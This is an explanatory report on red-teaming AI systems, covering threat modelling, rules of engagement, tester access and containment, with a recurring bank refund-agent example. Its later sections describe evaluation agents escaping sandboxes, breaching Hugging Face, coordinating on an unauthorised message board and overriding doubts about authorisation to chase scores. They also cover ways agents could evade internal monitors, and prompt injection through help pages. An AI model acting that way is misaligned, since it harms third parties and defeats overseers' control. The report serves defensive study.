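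Spring and Bawa make a similar case for testing as a whole. They argue that people who evaluate AI should build on TEVV, which software engineers have used for more than four decades, because the features said to set AI apart have always been present in software. Their first example is safety. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when operations happen in the wrong order and is therefore hard to reproduce. Designers of braking software for cars must also show that it copes with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software is unpredictable too. In 2021, researchers found a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, that could let an attacker take over the machine by changing a byte or so of network input.

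The first two points are persuasive, but the third runs several ideas together. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is not about chance, since a program can be too complicated to analyse and still do the same thing every time it receives the same input. If engineers repair the NGINX flaw, they can resend the same bytes to confirm that the attack fails. But if developers retrain a language model to refuse a request, it may refuse nineteen times and comply on the twentieth, or comply when someone rephrases the request. Race conditions are a better comparison because they vary from run to run, but engineers can usually trace them to code and correct it.

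Software TEVV also depends on a specification, because verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Nobody has written complete requirements for what a general-purpose chatbot should say, so the second DEF CON contest used the model card as a specification. This partly supports Spring and Bawa, since the organisers borrowed an idea from software testing and it made the results clearer. But the method still needs a lot of adapting, because a model card is short and written by the developer, and a harm the developer never thought about won't violate it.

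Supporters of separate institutions base their case on these differences. In *AI Red Teaming*, Peterson (2025) argues that models behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation in ways that are hard to detect with standard tests. She works in marketing for TrojAI, a company that sells AI security products, so she has a commercial interest in this argument. But academic researchers have made related proposals. Shayne Longpre and colleagues want a dedicated centre to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager have proposed separate bounty programmes, with rules suited to AI, that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Another worry is that if AI red teams adopt cybersecurity's rules while the technology is changing quickly, they may lock in the wrong structure.

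Peterson's argument mainly supports new tests, which a cyber red team could learn. The argument about reporting is stronger because a single weakness can affect models from several companies. Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one. Sinha and colleagues argue that better use of ordinary disclosure practice might have prevented this. Longpre's side could equally cite it as evidence that AI developers need a centre of their own to pass on such warnings.

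The argument about attackers also has a limit, because some harm occurs without an attacker, as when the bank's agent gives a customer bad advice. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams mostly consider harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. They advise these teams to consult psychologists about harm to users, and chemists or virologists about weapons. Once those experts are on the team, the remaining disagreement is largely about who leads it and whose procedures it follows. A security team with AI specialists seems the obvious choice for the bank's refund agent, since most of the danger comes from people trying to take money. A company offering a companion chatbot to lonely people has more reason to start with psychology.

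No one appears to have run a trial comparing merged teams with separate ones. The SEI exercise that Walsh and colleagues describe comes closest to testing the wider view of a system. A blue team designed defences for a hypothetical drone swarm guarding a military base, with AI models directing the flights and recognising people. A red team planned attacks without full knowledge of the design. Both teams used STPA-Sec, a method in which analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work backwards to the commands that could cause them.

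The red team devised 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the blue team's design, eleven were ones the blue team had failed to anticipate, and ten were rated at least partly successful. Many had little to do with fooling a model. In one successful attack, the red team exploited the fact that the drones were designed to leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous. This fits the claim that a team should look beyond the model. But the exercise took place largely on paper, so when the red team proposed patterns that might hide people from the cameras, the organisers could only record that the idea needed testing. No other red team attacked the same design by conventional means, so the exercise can't show that STPA-Sec found more than another method would have.

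### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveys published research and recent industry cases to ask whether red teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in their targets, participants, resources and use of the results. Gradient Flow's summary of the paper, *A Critical Look at Red-Teaming Practices in Generative AI*, adds that the results depended heavily on testers' skill and budgets. James Anderson made much the same complaint about tiger teams in 1972.

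Feffer and colleagues think red teaming may be valuable, and that companies may be using it well in private. But they think presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre when the public definitions are so loose. Customers learn very little from an announcement of "extensive red teaming" that doesn't describe the attackers, their access, the time they had or the repairs that followed.

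Red teams can best answer skeptics by pointing to flaws they have found. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red teaming and respond with case studies from Microsoft. They argue that red teaming should go beyond safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete systems. For example, a benchmark of chatbot answers would never have revealed the FFmpeg flaw. As with Multics, the product's engineers can also check a demonstrated flaw for themselves.

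Microsoft's case studies show that red teaming can find flaws, which Feffer and colleagues didn't deny. Microsoft chose the cases itself, and nobody knows how many flaws its team missed. Anderson's point that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown still applies when a developer offers red teaming as proof of safety. Regulators who write red teaming into law need to decide whether they want it to find flaws or to prove safety.

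### What the law requires, and how an audit differs

The EU has gone furthest in requiring red teaming. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later.

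Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model", which is the narrower target. A separate clause requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but doesn't require anyone to attack them. The article would apply to the maker of the bank's base model, if that model is large enough, but almost certainly not to the bank. The bank would have to undergo red teaming under the financial rules in DORA if supervisors selected it.

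Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists red teaming as one of several evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

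In the United States, the duty to report red-team results to the federal government ended when the 2023 order did. Some state legislation, such as Illinois SB 315, relies on audits. At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies regulate themselves under the accord, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce them.

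An auditor compares evidence with criteria set in advance and reports whether the organisation meets them. At the bank, the criterion might be that the agent never pays more than €200 without a clerk's approval. The auditor would examine a sample of payments, check who can change the limit and ask to see the approvals. A red team would instead try to get €5,000 out of the agent by any route its rules of engagement allow, including ones that nobody had thought to write a criterion for. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the bank has some assurance about the criteria on the list, whereas a red team's failure shows only that this team did not get the money.

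People often don't distinguish red teaming from auditing. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, finds that the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation have become less clear as models grow more capable. For example, a test for discrimination in a lending model can be called either red teaming or an audit. Under CISA's definition, most outside audits of an AI system's safety would count as red teaming.

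The two activities also work together. An auditor can check that the bank commissioned an attack, gave the attackers the access they needed and repaired what they found. Judging the quality of the attack is harder, because the auditor would have to know which attacks a capable team would have tried, and there is still little agreement on that for AI systems.

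## Choosing what to attack, from the first design onward

A red team never has time to try every route its rules allow, so it uses the threat model to choose. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company models threats before an exercise to decide which areas to test first. It considers the model's expected capabilities, problems seen in earlier models and likely uses. OpenAI staff set the first priorities, and outside testers later refine or widen them.

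### Building the threat model

The planner starts with the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, change or shut down. The bank would list the money that the refund tool can pay out, the customers' conversations and the fine-tuned weights, but it could easily forget others. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* lists eight classes of AI asset, including code written by AI tools and the identities under which agents act. The bank's agent has such an identity, because the payment system must check it before paying. A thief with the agent's password could order refunds without sending the model a message. Sinha and colleagues advise that, before the engagement starts, red teams put a value on each asset and estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it.

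The planner next lists the possible adversaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST report (Hamin, 2026), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, according to NIST's announcement. The bank's list might include a customer with a chat window, a contractor who edits help pages, the firm that sold the transcripts and an engineer with a cloud password. The planner records what each of them could normally access.

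The planner then maps how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from people or programs the bank doesn't control to ones it relies on. A customer's message crosses a boundary when it enters the application, and so does a help page that a contractor has edited. Both end up in the model's input, where the model may mistake them for the bank's instructions. The planner should therefore mark another boundary where the model's request reaches the refund tool, and treat that request as if the customer or the contractor had written it.

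Once the diagram is finished, the planner can trace and then rank attack paths, which are the sequences of steps that lead from something an adversary can reach to an asset. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, has a public threat model built on data-flow diagrams. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* begins with a table of what is in scope, including the marketplace where users get add-on skills and the links to services such as WhatsApp.

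### STRIDE, ATLAS and attack trees

STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats on the diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The planner considers all six at each component. When considering repudiation at the refund tool, for example, the planner might find that the payment log records only "agent" as the source of every refund, so the bank could not show which message or help page had caused a bad one.

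Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumes software behaves the same way every time. With a language model, a planner often has to ask how frequently an attack works, and can offer only statistical assurance that it won't work.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems. It is based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (MITRE, 2023). In one case, attackers defeated a tax authority's facial-recognition system, which led to losses of more than $77 million. The May 2026 data file lists 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims at each step, and 101 techniques for achieving them (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026).

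With ATLAS, a planner does not have to rely on imagination. MITRE (2026) studied incidents involving OpenClaw and found that common techniques included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. The bank's planner might have thought of the first two but never asked who can edit the agent's standing instructions. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that mapping the incidents as connected steps exposed chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on and defenders can focus on blocking.

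An attack tree shows how steps combine. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are either alternatives or steps that the attacker must complete together. Suppose the goal is to collect €10,000 in false refunds. Lying to the agent from many accounts costs €1,000, and bribing a clerk costs €5,000. Planting an instruction on a help page requires both a stolen password (€2,000) and a working instruction (€500), so that branch costs €2,500. These prices are invented, but the method is general. The planner adds the costs of joint steps and chooses the cheapest alternative. If the bank raises the cost of lying to €3,000, the help page becomes the cheapest route, and the attacker's minimum cost rises by only €1,500.

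### Tests before anything exists

A planner can test a system's plan before anyone writes code. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the red team first ask whether the project needs AI or whether its sponsors have fallen for "AI solutionism". If most of the bank's refund requests concern duplicate charges, a web form with fixed rules could handle those, and the language model would only explain the result, so no injected instruction could trigger those refunds.

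The managers also have to state what the system must never do. Majumdar and colleagues find that doing so often reveals assumptions nobody had noticed. The statement is most useful if someone can later test it. A rule such as "the agent must never send a refund to an account other than the one charged" is easier to test than "the agent must treat customers fairly", because a tester can try to make the agent send such a refund. The payment system can also enforce the refund rule whatever the model does.

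Permissions are the easiest part to check on paper. The bank's agent may pay up to €200 per refund, but nobody has limited the number of refunds, so 1,000 in one night would cost €200,000. Permissions on the machines used for development can be checked the same way. NVIDIA suggests different privileges for different phases, so that a break-in at one phase is less likely to spread. For example, researchers could keep using a file format that can run code while the bank blocks that format from its live systems.

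Majumdar and colleagues want designers to build in monitoring and control from the beginning, and red teams to check whether the planned oversight is practical. Suppose a clerk must approve each refund, the agent proposes 600 a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. The checks would take 20 hours a day. If the bank has assigned only one clerk, that clerk will soon be approving refunds without reading them. A team can also rehearse a scenario on paper. In one of NVIDIA's scenarios, someone scans the company's internal network from the server that runs a language model. By rehearsing it, the bank might discover that nobody is responsible for noticing such a scan.

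Majumdar and colleagues also recommend a pre-mortem before development begins, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader announces that the project has failed, and each team member privately writes down why. The team then works back from each reason to the decision that allowed it. Since everyone has been told to explain a failure, a junior engineer can name a weakness without seeming to attack the manager's plan.

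The bank's team might imagine that, a year after launch, the agent has paid €300,000 in false refunds and nobody noticed for a month. One member writes that the fraud alerts covered only payments above €500. Another writes that the clerks approved everything because their bonuses depended on how many cases they closed. A data-flow diagram would probably not have shown the bonuses. The method produces plausible causes but doesn't show how likely they are, so the team still has to rank them.

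### Ranking the paths

A common way to rank attack paths is to multiply the probability that an attack succeeds within a year by the loss it would cause. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Attack path at the bank | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lie to the agent about payments that went wrong | 40% | €60,000 | €24,000 |
| An outsider plants an instruction on a help page | 5% | €400,000 | €20,000 |
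| An attacker uses a backdoor in the downloaded model to extract customers' conversations | 0.5% | €3 million | €15,000 |

On these figures, the red team would start with the lying customers and leave the backdoor until last. But if the backdoor's probability is 1% instead of 0.5%, its expected loss doubles to €30,000 and it moves from last place to first. It overtakes the lying customers at 0.8%. The bank can't use experience to distinguish between these probabilities, because they mean one incident in 200, 125 or 100 years and the agent is new.

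The planner should therefore write each probability as a range and work out where the order of the three paths changes. If the backdoor's probability could be from 0.1% to 2%, its expected loss is between €3,000 and €60,000. The paths then have no firm order, and each should get some of the testing time.

How to divide that time depends partly on what a test could change. The bank already knows that customers lie, and its records probably show how often. It may not know whether the fine-tuned model can reproduce customers' conversations. A few days of testing could settle much of that, and if the model reveals almost nothing, the €3 million estimate was far too high. Some repairs make sense whatever the bank tests first. A daily cap on refunds would limit the first two losses, and removing names and account numbers from the transcripts before training would reduce the third.

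Multiplication also gives one loss of €3 million the same weight as fifty losses of €60,000. A small bank might survive the fifty smaller losses if they were spread over many years, but be ruined by the single large one. Its planner could reasonably rank any path with a ruinous loss at the top, even if the probability is tiny.

ATLAS offers some evidence about how likely an attack is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three maturity levels for techniques: feasible if the technique has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and realized if a real attacker has used it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by level. The levels are a rough guide, since a technique can count as realized after a single incident.

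### Why the cheapest path often avoids the model

The most probable attack in the table requires no knowledge of AI. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is typical. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would shift a model's output, so an attacker can use it to find the changes most likely to fool the model. Calculating it normally requires the model's weights or a good substitute for the model, and many papers on adversarial examples assume the attacker has one or the other.

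Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

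At Facebook, spammers had to get past several layers of filters. The first layers blocked large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many messages, and few messages reached the layer where deep learning mattered most. The system also delayed its response, which made it harder for spammers to learn from failures.

The paper's third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack looks more efficient when measured in queries, although it may have taken much more of their time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in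 money, and none counted human effort.

Real attackers want money or data, and the model is only one component they may have to get past. MITRE describes how a security researcher in January 2026 found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet, which could let an attacker obtain passwords and run commands without having to trick the model. At the bank, a red team should try false claims and stolen passwords before attacks that require the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that defenses are worthwhile even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

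### The case for studying unused attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove the claim in their title, because investigators may be unable to tell whether an attacker used gradients. They support research into forensic methods that could detect this. The question remained open in May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence.

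Defenders may need to prepare for an attack even if no criminal has used it. Karger and Schell's compiler trap door existed only on paper when they published it, and it later influenced the Orange Book's rules for the highest grade. More recently, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some seemed strong because they made standard gradient attacks fail, but new techniques developed for the paper got past seven of the nine.

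Testers can also use a gradient attack in place of a slower one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and assumes that this attacker otherwise follows the same strategy as one with gradients. If so, a laboratory attack quickly finds weaknesses that a patient criminal could also find. The assumption is less safe for a system like Facebook's, which blocks repeated attempts.

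Attacks can also become easier to carry out. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. The sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and the risk ratings are Anthropic's own. Planners still have good reason to reconsider any attack path they dismissed because it required an expert.

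The bank should follow the realistic-attacker argument for most of its testing time and reserve a smaller share for unused attacks whose damage would be very expensive or slow to repair. Repairing a backdoor in the base model would be both, since the bank might have to replace the model and repeat its own training.

### Harm without a human attacker

A list of adversaries is little help with accidents. For example, a customer in debt could get wrong advice about a missed payment even though nobody on the bank's list wants that. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a similar worry about OpenClaw, that agents with too many permissions may delete users' files. For such harm, the planner can keep the assets and the diagram but replace the adversaries with ordinary conditions, such as an ambiguous question or an outdated help page. STPA-Sec, the method in the SEI's drone exercise, suits this work because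 its analysts start from losses. The bank can also estimate the probability of common errors by checking a sample of ordinary conversations, though such a sample would reveal little about a determined attacker.

Sinha and colleagues note that ordinary threat models don't allow for a model that itself acts against instructions, because the software is then the adversary. They point to insider threats as a parallel. In 2025 they thought such systems had posed very little risk so far, but that the concern might grow as agents became more capable. In May 2026, National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) described the risk of AI systems departing from their authorised limits as having "accelerated".

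An insider already has legitimate access, so barriers against outsiders don't protect against one. MITRE has planned research on how to tell whether insiders are using common behaviours benignly or maliciously, and the bank would face the same difficulty. A €150 refund looks the same in the payment log whether the agent was correct, deceived or disobedient. The planner can start by asking how much damage the agent could do with its present permissions if it ignored every instruction, without first working out why it might. The answer shows where the bank needs spending limits that the agent can't change and logs that it can't edit.

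Some safeguards against dishonest employees work less well on models. A bank can check a clerk's references and deter dishonesty with the threat of prosecution, but it can't deter a model in the same way. Banks also split sensitive jobs between two people because both are unlikely to be dishonest at once. Two copies of the same model may well fail on the same input, so a second copy that checks the first one's refunds is a much weaker safeguard than a second clerk.

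## Scope, access and containment of the test

Once the bank has ranked its attack paths, it has to decide how far a red team may follow them and record this in the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues point out that the rules also influence the results, because they favour certain risks, methods and kinds of expertise. If the bank's rules leave out the help pages, the red team won't find a weakness there, and the final report will look better than it should.

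### The clauses

The bank should start the rules with a list of the machines, accounts and web pages that the team may attack, and treat everything else as out of bounds. "The refund agent" is too vague a target, since it could mean the model, the application or the payment system behind them. The bank should also decide whether the testers may deceive its staff.

Some actions are forbidden even against a listed target. The bank might let the team send a refund to a test account but never to a real customer. It might also let the team show that it is able to delete the transcripts, as long as it doesn't delete any. Sinha and colleagues call such limits red lines and see them as a way to prevent incidental losses.

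The testers also need accounts with the same permissions as the attacker in the threat model. Separate accounts help the few people who know about the test distinguish it from a real break-in during the same week, and let the bank cancel all the testers' access on the last day. With a written list of who had which privileges, the bank could answer the kind of rumour that followed the attack on Multics.

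A successful attack can put customers' conversations on a tester's laptop, so the rules should cover what testers may copy, where they keep it and when they delete it. In an AI test, the attacks need similar care. OpenAI warns that red teaming can create information hazards, because a little-known jailbreak could help others misuse the model if it leaks.

Some testers now bring their own AI models. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded a programme that lets approved security firms use its cyber models on clients' systems without giving the clients access to the models. According to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, the programme's safeguards, including identity checks, logging and human oversight, vary by engagement. A client that wants a record of everything the tester's model did therefore has to ask for it in the contract.

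Stopping conditions are events that require the team to pause the test. The bank's list might include a real customer losing money, the payment system slowing down, or a tester ending up on a machine that isn't on the target list. People must be able to observe each condition as it happens. "Stop if the test causes serious harm" is inadequate because a tester would have to decide during the test what counts as serious.

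The bank can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Its agent runs on a rented cloud, so the team also has to follow the cloud company's terms. An outside payment processor would have to give its own permission. Someone with the power to bind the bank should sign the authorisation, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. Sinha and colleagues complain that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research, although this matters most to uninvited researchers.

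The last clauses deal with reporting and publication. A flaw that allows unlimited refunds shouldn't wait for the final report, so the rules should set a deadline in hours for anything that serious. They should also settle who carries out coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public, on agreed terms. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties like this:

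| Subject | Host organisation | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the evidence it wants, such as reports or demonstrations | Advise on the rules from experience, put the host's goals first and keep to the agreed threat model |
| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testers, for example through bug bounties and exemptions for research | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
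| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and permit publication after a grace period | Communicate flaws in line with that policy |
| Coordinated disclosure | Decide who is responsible for it and tell the red team how it is going | Carry it out if responsible; otherwise consider asking about progress |

Elsewhere in their paper, Sinha and colleagues mention that rules of engagement should also balance risks to other stakeholders. But the table gives duties to only two parties, and neither has to stop a test that goes wrong or warn outsiders it has harmed. Both duties would have mattered in the accidents of 2026.

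### How much the testers can see

| What the testers get | What they can learn | Whom they resemble |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether the safeguards stop an ordinary user | A customer, or anyone who can open an account |
| The model without its safeguards | What the model could do if every safeguard failed | An attacker who has already got past the filters |
| The weights | Whether further training removes the model's refusals, and which small changes to an input fool it | A thief, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
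| Source code, internal documents and staff | Whether the safeguards cover everything the owner thinks they cover, and who reacts to an alert | A dishonest employee, a long-term intruder, or an AI agent working inside the company |

More access doesn't always make a better test. OpenAI notes that testers who get an early model without its safeguards can discover new dangerous abilities, but they can't find gaps in safeguards that haven't been added yet. A company that wants to find both needs a second test with the safeguards in place. For the bank, the third row is more realistic than it sounds, because anyone can download its base model and practise on it.

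A tester with the source code may find a flaw in a day that would take an outsider months, which partly makes up for how short most tests are. But the tester should then try to exploit the flaw with only the access a real attacker would have, since some flaws cannot be exploited from outside.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test that went through both steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the product was built. It later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Other protections at first seemed to make them impossible to exploit, but the team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

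Testers need the deepest level of access to answer some questions. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI told it about incidents that internal monitoring had caught. METR (2026) warned that if a future model caused far fewer incidents, the reason might be that the model had learned to evade the monitoring. Testers who only exchange messages with a model before its release can't rule this out.

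### Choosing, paying and protecting the team

OpenAI chooses outside testers to suit the areas it wants to examine, including natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics and particular languages. It expects the work to demand more expertise as models improve. Someone who isn't a chemist may be unable to tell whether an alarming chemistry answer would work. CAISI's team had specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, and it needed both skills to attack ChatGPT Agent. The bank's team should probably include a fraud investigator, who would know how customers try to deceive the bank.

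The bank's own staff know the system best, but they may report to the manager who wants to launch it. An outside firm has a different conflict of interest because it hopes the bank will hire it again. A fixed fee pays a lazy tester as much as a thorough one, while a bounty for each flaw encourages testers to report ten versions of the same jailbreak and avoid slow investigations. The bank could pay for the testers' time and have someone outside the project choose the team and receive its report. Even unpaid evaluators may depend on a developer for access, and the developer can decline to invite them back if it dislikes their conclusions.

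Testers who try to make a model produce abuse, threats or encouragement to self-harm have to read the results. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to testers with the risk to content moderators, and advise red teams to limit testers' exposure and provide recovery services. The rules of engagement could let a tester leave a topic without losing pay. An automated judge can reduce how much people read, but someone still has to check a sample of its decisions.

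### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In 2026 the non-profits METR and Redwood Research tried out the deepest level of access at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from each organisation tested OpenAI's monitoring system, which watched the company's own AI agents for unintended behaviour, from 21 July to 11 August. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered and to learn whether agents could disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

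AI companies worry that outside evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the reviewers on site, and the reviewers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions.

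OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers about what had been removed. METR had a better arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets, and without it readers can't tell whether a cut changes the meaning.

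OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Rein and Kaufman also assessed the system only as it stood on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. So the public knows that the old system had serious flaws, but has only OpenAI's word that it has fixed them. A clause providing for a return visit would have helped.

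METR had tried something similar at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks there imagining he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model. He had to find a way to start a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. Both exercises used a person to imitate an AI insider, which is safer than asking an AI system to try. In ordinary capability tests, however, the AI system does the attacking.

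### When the agent under test breaks the rules

The penalties that help keep human testers within the rules of engagement don't deter an AI agent. The agent receives a task, some tools and perhaps a sentence about scope, and its training has rewarded it for completing tasks. In a test of hacking ability, the agent is told to attack something, and the developer may have switched off the safeguards that would make it refuse. It may then treat a stated limit as another obstacle to completing the task.

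OpenAI ran such a test in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so it reduced their refusals and left out the filters used in its public products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

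An unreleased research model drove most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives part of the explanation. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent more computation on reasoning sometimes turned to riskier methods. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had concluded from published material that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the extra attacks didn't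 improve their scores.

Some agents mentioned the limits in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused over a similar doubt, and within six minutes a different agent posted an order to go ahead. Stating the scope in the instructions may be worthwhile, but it can't keep a test contained.

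In *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, Avcioglu (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that one OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. In early July agents caused an outage, and the security team made repairs and evaluations resumed. The leaders who handled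 the outage didn't know how significant the earlier observations were.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, notified the owners of the other services and reported the software flaws to the vendor. It also paused workloads in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before restarting it. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the breach with contributions from OpenAI.

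According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then discovered that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations. If developers also simulated the outside companies, they could study how agents treat the limits of a test without putting real companies at risk.

### Containing the test

Developers have good reason to switch off a model's refusals when they measure what it can do, because a refusal hides the ability. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a developer can let the model attempt every attack while a separate system watches what it does and where it connects. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that its production system-level guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

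The test also needs technical isolation, including for any service the sandbox shares with other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now designs its controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service doesn't by itself open a way to the internet. OpenAI has also removed some shared services and attacked its own research environments to look for gaps. The same precautions apply to training runs. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary danger, and the bank could guard against it by having someone check before every run that the test system can't reach the outside world.

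The bank could build a copy of the payment system, with invented customers and no connection to real money, to test its refund agent. The copy will differ from the original in ways that may hide a flaw, so after the isolated test the bank could run a short one on the live system, with a clerk watching and a €100 limit on the agent's total payouts. It should also give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish a task, and cap the time they can spend trying.

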